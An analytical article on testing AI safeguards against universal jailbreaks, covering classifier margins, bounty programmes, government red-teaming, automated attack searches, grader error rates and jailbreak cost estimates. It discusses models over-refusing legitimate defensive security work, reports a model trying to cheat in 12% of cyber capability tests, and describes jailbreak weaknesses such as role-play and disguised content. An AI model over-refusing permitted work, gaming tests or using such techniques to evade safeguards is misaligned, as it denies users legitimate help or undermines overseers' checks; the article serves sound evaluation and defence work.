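To see how the margin weakens a jailbreak, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), and truly harmful requests score at least 0.8. With the threshold at 0.8, a disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 would get a request scored 0.9 through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the same disguise takes that request only to 0.7, and the classifier still blocks it. The disguise would still get a harmless request through by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.4, but the attacker gains almost nothing from that.

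The margin does not protect against a universal jailbreak of this classifier, which would lower every score to nearly zero. Because of the margin, getting an answer to a blocked request is also weak evidence of a serious jailbreak, so testers need to show which category the answer belongs to. This question was central in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered to be within the margin.

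The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to that bypass widens the margin. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The case that blocking hurts defence

Security professionals object that these blocks hinder the people who fix flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Attackers can avoid refusals by using an open model with its safeguards removed, an option unavailable to defenders whose employers allow only commercial services. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But his concern is largely that automated defences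 are not mature enough to rely on, which looser safeguards would not fix.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It also measures how often its models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits. With all safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. OpenAI removes the checks around the model for vetted defenders, but this raised the figure only to 2%, so almost all of the refusals must have come from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers to a smaller group of approved users, completed 95%. An earlier specialist version had completed 57.3%, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals.

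The developers' main reply is to give more help to people whose identity and purpose they have checked, and keep stricter limits for everyone else. SpecterOps' chief technology officer says GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for some research problems that his team had worked on with earlier models, on and off, for weeks without success. His comment appears in OpenAI's announcement, so it is weak evidence of the typical benefit, but it suggests what defenders without such access may be missing. Vetting also takes time and favours established firms over the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software.

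Anthropic also argues that the wide margin let it release Fable 5's other abilities to the general public. It expected the false positives to frustrate users and says it will keep reducing them. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but it depends on how much harm the margin prevents. We can't judge this from refusal rates, which don't measure how many attacks were prevented or how many flaws stayed unfixed.

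## How testers search for universal jailbreaks

When a developer reports that testers found no universal jailbreak, either the safeguards were strong or the search was weak. To judge which, a reader needs to know who the testers were, what they knew about the defences, which questions or tasks the jailbreak had to work on, how long they had, what they earned, and when the search ended. Developers use bounties that pay outsiders for successful attacks, tests by expert teams, and automated searches run by other models, often all on the same release, and the results can differ sharply.

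### Setting up a search

In a black-box search, testers see only what an ordinary user would see. In a grey-box search, they also get some inside information, such as which classifier blocked a request. Grey-box searches suit a developer that wants to find and fix weaknesses quickly before launch.

The model must also be able to do what the test asks, or its lack of skill will look like good protection. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, including exploiting software flaws and building ransomware, and designed them so that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. So when testers could not get Fable 5 to finish a task, the likely reason was a refusal or a block.

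An attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each one. In one of OpenAI's tests, an adaptive attacker makes *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would pass a test of ten attempts 90% of the time, but a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

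### Anthropic's first two public tests

Anthropic's early bounties were invitation-only and ran through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes their shift to universal jailbreaks in areas including CBRN and cybersecurity.

To test Anthropic's prototype classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 actively took part. They could use any jailbreaking technique on the ten questions and could earn up to $15,000, depending on how well they did. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of work, a conservative figure based on usage logs. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

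One report at first seemed to have succeeded because an error in the software around the model had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, which had worked. But an attacker would not have cared which part failed, and testing the classifiers alone would have missed the error.

Anthropic says the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. The refusals gave it an advantage that a commercial product could not have, because a classifier that blocks a large share of ordinary chemistry questions is hard to get past. The test is good evidence that classifiers can resist skilled attackers when the developer accepts frequent refusals of harmless requests and heavy computing use, but much weaker evidence about a system that people would want to use.

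Anthropic then improved the classifiers and, in February 2025, opened a week-long public demonstration with eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, for a total of roughly 3,700 hours. All 339 passed the first level. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, required the attacker to supply part of the answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

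If Anthropic had planned a five-day demonstration, it would have reported that nobody got through. The two tests are also less different than "none" and "one" suggest. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour of work. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then:

P(none) = e^(−λT)

Testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work on the demonstration. At that rate, they would have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. They could therefore easily have found none in the prototype even if its defences were no better than the demonstration's. Finding none in 3,000 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. The real rate probably isn't constant, because testers learn as they go, and the late cluster of successes is consistent with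 such learning.

Anthropic paid the four winning entrants $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants combined. Prizes are a cheap way to buy effort, but almost everyone goes unpaid, and a professional who can charge for their time may not take part. Anthropic also didn't announce the prizes until two days after the contest started, and it promised them only to the first to succeed, though it chose to reward two entrants who succeeded later.

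The most successful methods in the demonstration exploited four weaknesses. Some disguised harmful content, which the output classifier had difficulty recognising. Others used the model's tendency to role-play, which can conflict with its training to refuse. Some exploited safeguards that depend too much on familiar dangerous words. The rest exploited the model's difficulty in distinguishing text it should treat as instructions from other text.

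### Later bounties

Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only round that May, with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. Participants attacked them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved to Claude Opus 4 when that model came out. The company now runs a permanent programme that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Unlike a test before release, a permanent programme can catch weaknesses that appear when a developer retunes its safeguards after launch.

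OpenAI's biology bounties reserve the top reward for a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question. The first bounty covered ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI kept its format and rewards for GPT-5, with testing from mid-September 2025. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.5 round, which opened in April 2026, to its desktop coding application, Codex Desktop, which means the result would not cover the same model in ChatGPT.

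OpenAI made the scheme permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000, then ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) does not report how many people had tried the earlier challenges or whether anyone had won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because the old one had attracted too few skilled people.

The one-prompt rule makes entries easy to compare and targets the kind of jailbreak that would spread most easily, because anyone can copy a prompt. But it gives testers less reason to look for methods that adapt to each refusal, which a determined attacker would use. Anthropic's bounties have a related gap, because a fixed list of questions provides little evidence about long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

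Anthropic's bounties for Fable 5, which it ran with Gray Swan, were built around such tasks. Participants worked in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They could write the system prompt and use other models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. In the public competition, they made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks each worked on one task, and both tasks were simpler and had more legitimate uses than the others. A private competition received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic then began paying these participants by the hour, partly because the challenge was so hard that they might have lost interest.

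Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about these results. Participants had no API access, so they could not automate attacks on a large scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The public competition also used Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the released model.

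### Expert teams before release

Government institutes and specialist companies draw on fewer people's ideas than a bounty does, but they can spend longer on each idea and often have better access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how AISI attacked the system and reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the chain of thought of the reasoning model that checks answers, and they could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message.

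AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, and some kept working throughout long agent tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A developer can truthfully say it has dealt with every reported jailbreak while its own testers believe more exist. It is therefore useful to know what testers found in the last round and whether that round came after the last set of fixes.

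Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, using both human experts and automated methods. OpenAI first checked whether each attack worked on several examples, then ran the promising ones on longer cyber benchmarks, because it was most concerned about attacks that keep working throughout agent tasks. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything the testers found.

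Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required an attack to unlock behaviour that the policy blocks and leave the model able to do the task well. This is a sensible standard for severity, but it excludes attacks that worked only partly or made the model less capable. Developers should report those too, because another tester might be able to improve them.

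OpenAI prefers organisations that have tested several of its models, since they already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks. But a stable group of testers may keep looking in the same places, and the developer may become good at stopping that group's methods in particular. A bounty open to new people helps guard against both problems.

The tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards show how much the result depends on who is searching for the jailbreak. Some of the testers in the table attacked Opus 4.8 while it had very similar safeguards.

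| Search | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs, a red-teaming company | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company | About ten days | Exploit for a Firefox flaw and success on some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
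| AISI | A short period before launch | Answers to single cyber requests, and some steps of longer agent tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The public bounty produced by far the most attempts, but AISI made more progress towards a general method within days. Its testers combined manual and automated attacks and had help from cybersecurity experts. AISI cautions that the time its testers took does not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, partly because they were still adapting their methods to long agent tasks. They had not been able to reliably get the model to complete long tasks, and they were still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

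Trajectory Labs' result also shows how a deadline can limit what testers find. The company had developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. A team that had only a week and first saw the safeguards in their final form might have found nothing.

Governments are likely to do more of this testing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic will give selected government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Anthropic has also described working more closely with the US government on tests before release.

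### Automated search

Automated search uses a model or an algorithm to generate attacks, test them and improve the ones that come closest to working. It can run after every change to the safeguards, which would be too expensive with human testers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 80 years of work for a single A100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip.

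OpenAI tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known software flaws, to see whether they worked across many tasks and whether they made the model less capable. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under the best jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none.

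The zero result applies only to that one attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks of the same model in all of its rounds, often within hours, so a small expert team found methods that a very large automated search had missed. Automated attackers tend to explore the kinds of attack their designers have in mind, and to favour whatever scores well with the automated grader. An expert can notice an odd reply and try something nobody had planned. Similarly, jailbreaks assembled by FAR.AI's experts covered more domains than randomly assembled ones.

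GPU-hours are also a poor measure of how thorough a search was. For Astra, OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its search. That figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, so it can't be compared with the total for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that newer attackers, such as its GPT-Red model, find more with the same amount of computing.

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker could break a task into pieces and go back to an earlier point when a safeguard blocked it, which participants in the public bounty could not do. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their normal safeguards on, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same, this comparison is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much harder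 to beat. The tasks were short, however, so it is weaker evidence about long attacks. Anthropic later changed some of the tasks and the grader, reran the test, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

Some automated tests only replay attacks that testers already know. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression testing, which checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds still fail. For Astra, OpenAI ran the old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits, and none produced a working exploit that counted. But the search for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Similarly, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single harmful requests and got no help, but AISI soon built a new jailbreak that worked on such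 requests.

Average block rates can mislead in the same way, because an attacker who keeps trying can succeed even if most prompts fail. Before the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic tested its improved classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them, but four entrants still got past all eight levels of the demonstration within a week.

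### Rules that favour one side

The demonstration was easier to beat than Anthropic's live service would have been. An automated grader showed participants whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which for a chemical weapon would be slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept setting them off. On the live service, it could investigate their accounts and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

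Account bans matter most for methods that need many failed attempts. OpenAI expects frequent refusals and bans to slow down anyone who needs repeated help with a biological weapon. A tester who can fail thousands of times without being banned may find a jailbreak that an ordinary user would lose their account trying to develop. But once the method exists, someone else can use it without repeating those failures. Tests without bans are therefore better evidence of whether a jailbreak exists than of how easily an attacker could find it unnoticed. To measure how easily an attacker could do so, organisers can record when their monitoring would have led to a ban and let the tester continue.

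The rules must also specify how much outside help a tester can use. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws with Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers hid their goal and asked for parts of the task that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

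Anthropic argues that the weaker model could probably have done as well without Fable 5.1. If so, these sessions provide little evidence about Fable 5.1's safeguards. Testers can check by comparing these results with what the weaker model achieves on the same tasks, with the same amount of human help but no access to Fable 5.1. A real attacker would not care which model made the attack succeed, so organisers who count only what one model does alone should also run that comparison.

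## How a claimed jailbreak is checked and its difficulty measured

A tester who reports a universal jailbreak may have only a few alarming answers, all from one model on one afternoon. Whoever receives the report has to check whether the method works again, whether it works on requests the tester didn't choose, and whether the answers would help anyone do harm. Testers also measure how hard the method was to find, using hours of expert work or dollars. In mid-2026, two groups reached seemingly opposite results on difficulty for the same model.

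### From repeating the result to testing long tasks

The easiest check is to repeat the result in a fresh conversation, then send the same request without the jailbreak. If the model answers anyway, the result doesn't show that the jailbreak works. Models and their safeguards both behave somewhat randomly. When Timm and colleagues sent 360 harmful requests to four models ten times each with no jailbreak, a service might block a request on one try and let it through to the model on the next. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one of the requests at least once, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15.

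A method that works half the time has a 31% chance of succeeding on at least three of four tries, so three successes out of four are weak evidence that a method is reliable. Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes 103 attempts to tell a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. Even then, the tester has a 5% chance of passing the weaker method and a 20% chance of failing the stronger one.

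The method then has to work on requests its inventor has not seen. Someone who has spent days adjusting a prompt until it gets answers to five questions may have fitted it to those five, so another person should choose new requests from the same domain and apply the method unchanged.

If the method still works, graders have to judge whether the answers are accurate and detailed enough to use. They can compare the answers with those of a helpful-only version of the model, which shows the best answers the model could give, to see how much the jailbreak reduced their quality. They can also compare them with public sources, because an answer as good as the helpful-only model's may still add nothing to what an attacker could find in a textbook. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

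Long tasks come last because they cost the most to run. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at each turn will spend far more and get worse work from the model. The tester therefore has the model attempt a whole task with the jailbreak in place. Someone should also read the records of the successful runs, because a model that gets the hidden flag through a mistake in the test has not shown that it can carry out the attack. According to OpenAI, AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber capability tests.

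### Rubrics, experts and model graders

Most graders work from a rubric, a checklist of key points like the one Sharma and colleagues used. Timm and colleagues built theirs by collecting ten answers to each request from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and merging the key points into one list. They counted only points that would help an attacker, so a long but safe answer scores zero.

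A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on FAR.AI's three checks. An answer had to reach 0.75 for compliance and for relevance to the attacker's goal, and 0.5 for the share of harmful checklist points it covered. Relevance needs its own score because a jailbreak can distort a request so badly that the model answers an easier or different question.

These rubrics do not directly assess accuracy, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge. If DeepSeek's answers contained a mistake, other models may earn points for repeating it. Because anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an answer that only satisfies the rubric may contain little that an attacker couldn't get from that model. The scores are therefore evidence of how well safeguards hold, but provide very little evidence of uplift.

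Subject experts can catch factual errors, but they are expensive and do not always agree. Timm and colleagues had two experts review each of the more technical requests in their set, 180 in all. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where harmful procedures overlap with legitimate work. No subject expert graded the models' answers. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 of the answers by hand. For technical requests, they checked whether the answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, which is a less demanding test than whether it was correct.

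The automated grader agreed with the final human labels on 89% of those 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Its errors varied by domain. It missed a third of real successes in biology but only 11.4% in cyber, and it wrongly flagged 7.6% of failures in chemistry.

The human labellers also made mistakes. Reviewers took a second, blind look at the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, and they reversed 18 of the human labels. The first labellers had marked five of 100 GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, and the reviewers rejected all five of those labels. Because the reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, their corrections could only raise the grader's measured agreement with the human labels, which was 86% before the review. They would also have missed any answer that the grader and the first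 labeller both got wrong.

Testers also need to measure how much a jailbreak lowers the quality of a model's answers, a loss sometimes called the "jailbreak tax". The loss was large for the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4, but close to nothing for the best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found the loss disappearing as models become more capable. A tester can check any method by asking questions with known answers, with and without the jailbreak. It would be a mistake to assume a loss without measuring it or to rely on it as a safeguard.

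### When most flagged successes are false

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on a well-defended model and 1% of them really succeed. The grader catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags only 2% of failures. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 real successes and 19.8 of the 990 failures, so only about 32% of the roughly 29 flagged cases are real.

In general, if a share *p* of attempts succeed, the grader catches a share *s* of the successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, then:

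P(real, given a flag) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 20% of attempts succeeded instead, about 92% of the same grader's flags would be correct. Its errors therefore distort comparisons between models. The strong model's true success rate of 1% would be measured as 2.9%, while the weak model's true rate of 20% would be measured as 20.6%. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, only about a quarter of flags would be correct if 1% of attempts succeeded.

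A person can catch false flags by reading every flagged answer, which is practical when there are 29 of them. Requiring one method to succeed on many requests also helps. A 2.3% rate of false flags would produce fewer than two false successes on 72 requests, far too few to make a useless method look universal. This protection fails if a feature of the method, such as an unusual format, causes the grader's error, because the same error then recurs on every request.

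Tests that fail a model after a single successful attack are especially sensitive to false positives from the grader. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own tests of repeated attacks. A good score over many attempts there requires both the model and the grader to be robust, and OpenAI expects those results to vary more.

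Missed successes cause the opposite problem. If a grader misses 23.6% of real successes, a method has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of real successes, a method that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. These estimates are rough because they assume that the misses are spread evenly, and the biology figure comes from just 60 answers. But they suggest that a count of universal jailbreaks based on this grader is more likely to be too low than too high.

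### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, using their own tests. FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on several companies' models for its leaderboard, launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, 21 add something to the context, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and six are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

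The researchers tested 1,500 of those combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 using blocks that tend to work, without tailoring them to any particular model. Every attack was static, meaning it did not change in response to the model's replies.

The 360 requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (combined), explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whoever asked, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly. Since running everything on everything would have cost too much, each combination went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

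- It had to work on at least half of eight requests.
- It then had to work on at least half of 24 new ones.
- Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain.

The 72 requests in the last stage include the 32 from the first two stages, which slightly favours methods that were lucky early on, but the other 40 are new.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of each one found at random |
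|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Yet both approaches tended to do best against the same models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

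Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, compared with none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. This pattern is consistent with a developer fixing one topic at a time.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology against any of the four models in the table. The grader's misses may explain part of this result for Grok and Gemini, but both services also blocked most biology requests before they reached the model, even with no jailbreak attached. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of biology requests this way, but none about explosives or cyberattacks.

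FAR.AI turned the list of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably produce usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. A failure is more useful than a pass for judging a supplier, because it shows that the model is vulnerable to attacks other companies already block, whereas a pass does not show that the model is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts.

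A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as a test as developers learn what is on it. FAR.AI gave companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the problems it found. A developer could block the attack combinations in that report without making its models much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as methods change. Its July results also cover models that developers have since replaced or are replacing.

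### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These figures imply that it spent a total of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every domain, but the technical results do not support that reading.

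An attacker needs only one method, and doesn't know in advance which will work. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who tries combinations one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and runs the full 103-attempt test only on those that pass the first screen. Their estimate is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

They then raise it when the successful combinations are near-copies. By this measure, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 outside biology, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro $307 to $581. The two methods can produce very different estimates. For Grok 4.5 on cyber requests, the simple average is $24 and the estimate for an attacker working in sequence is $206.

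The last part of the formula has no finite value for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no combination worked on either model. The researchers replaced the zero successes with three, the largest average number that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. On that assumption, an attacker would expect to try about a third of the pool before finding a working combination, at a cost of about $14,200.

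The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If three combinations in every 1,000 worked, about 63% of attackers would find one before spending the average amount. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The same figure appears for every model and domain with no success, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on biology, so we can't use it to tell which of them is harder to break. It also comes from a different calculation than the $58, so dividing one by the other exaggerates the gap. With the sequential estimate for both, breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5, depending on the domain.

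The researchers varied the assumptions behind the estimate, and the order of the models stayed the same each time, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they left out the chance that the developer notices and bans the account.

### What zero successes prove

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about:

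*p* ≤ 3/*n*

With no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With none in 1,000, it could be 0.3%.

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on GPT-5.6 Sol without success, so up to 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, might still be universal jailbreaks. The search shows that working combinations are rare, but there could be a great many of them. The true upper limit is somewhat higher, because the grader and the early screening could have missed a combination that worked.

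The expert's 500 combinations do not tighten this bound, because they were not a random sample. Attempts in a bounty are even less like a random sample. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, which would put the rate below 0.003% if the attempts were independent. But many attempts were people retrying variations of an idea that had already failed for them, so the effective number of independent attempts was much smaller.

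The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack that testers tried. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They expect dynamic attacks to work better than static ones against the strongest models.

### Hours of expert time

AISI measures difficulty by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found one for every system it had tested, though some took far longer than others.

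| What AISI's experts attacked | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes for the first, over 7 hours for the second |
| One model, on different topics | About 5 hours for biological misuse, about 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Recent models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, on cyber requests | 6 hours |

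The first three rows come from the trends report and from Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team broke the model in the first row in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but had to invent a new attack for the second model, which took seven hours. The 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects whether the team already knew an attack that worked. If someone had published the second attack a week earlier, the second model might also have taken ten minutes.

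Each recorded time is also a single result from one unusually skilled team, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress, so equal times for an old model and a new one could mean that the new one is better defended.

The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's press account of AISI's work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI changed the safeguards several times after AISI found the jailbreak, but that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and nobody has reported how long the final version would have lasted.

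Time is still a useful measure of difficulty when the differences are large. The same team, attacking the same model, needed thirty times as long for biology as for other topics. Uncertainty about the method can't easily explain a gap that large, though it could explain one between five hours and seven.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. But according to OpenAI, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing before release, often within hours. Both results can be correct because the two groups tested different things.

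AISI's experts had inside information about OpenAI's safeguards and could adapt their attacks as they went. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and sent them through the ordinary API. It tested only chat, with at most a scripted follow-up, while AISI's tests included long agent tasks.

The safeguards had also changed. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after its 9 July release, so its testers may have faced defences that OpenAI had already improved in response to AISI's findings.

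AISI's result is stronger evidence on whether GPT-5.6 Sol can be jailbroken at all, because one working method proves that a weakness existed, while a failed search can only limit how common such weaknesses are among the attacks it covered. AISI also expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks after the fixes. FAR.AI's result is better evidence about an attacker who combines known techniques without inside information. Such a person would probably fail with GPT-5.6 Sol and succeed quickly with Grok 4.5. Neither result shows how long a skilled outsider without AISI's access would need. OpenAI's account of AISI's findings covers only cyber requests.

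### Plain attack success rates

Many published tests report only an attack success rate, averaged over many attacks and requests. This takes less work than looking for universal jailbreaks, but the average doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If a tester tries 100 methods on each of 50 requests and 10% of the attempts succeed, the model could have ten universal jailbreaks, with ten methods that worked on every request and 90 that never worked. It could also have none, because the success rate would be the same if each method worked on a different set of five requests.

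Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards of each of 54 models. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, it is 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical misuse. These figures allow a quick comparison of new releases and are more current than FAR.AI's July results. But a 1.4% rate might come from a few reliable methods or from occasional lucky attempts, and reliable methods are much more useful to an attacker.

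Some scores combine resistance to attack with other qualities. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that also considers whether models answer harmless requests. This discourages developers from making models that refuse everything. But a model's score could rise because it became more helpful, with no change in how well it resists jailbreaks, so an assessor should look at the adversarial part of the score separately.

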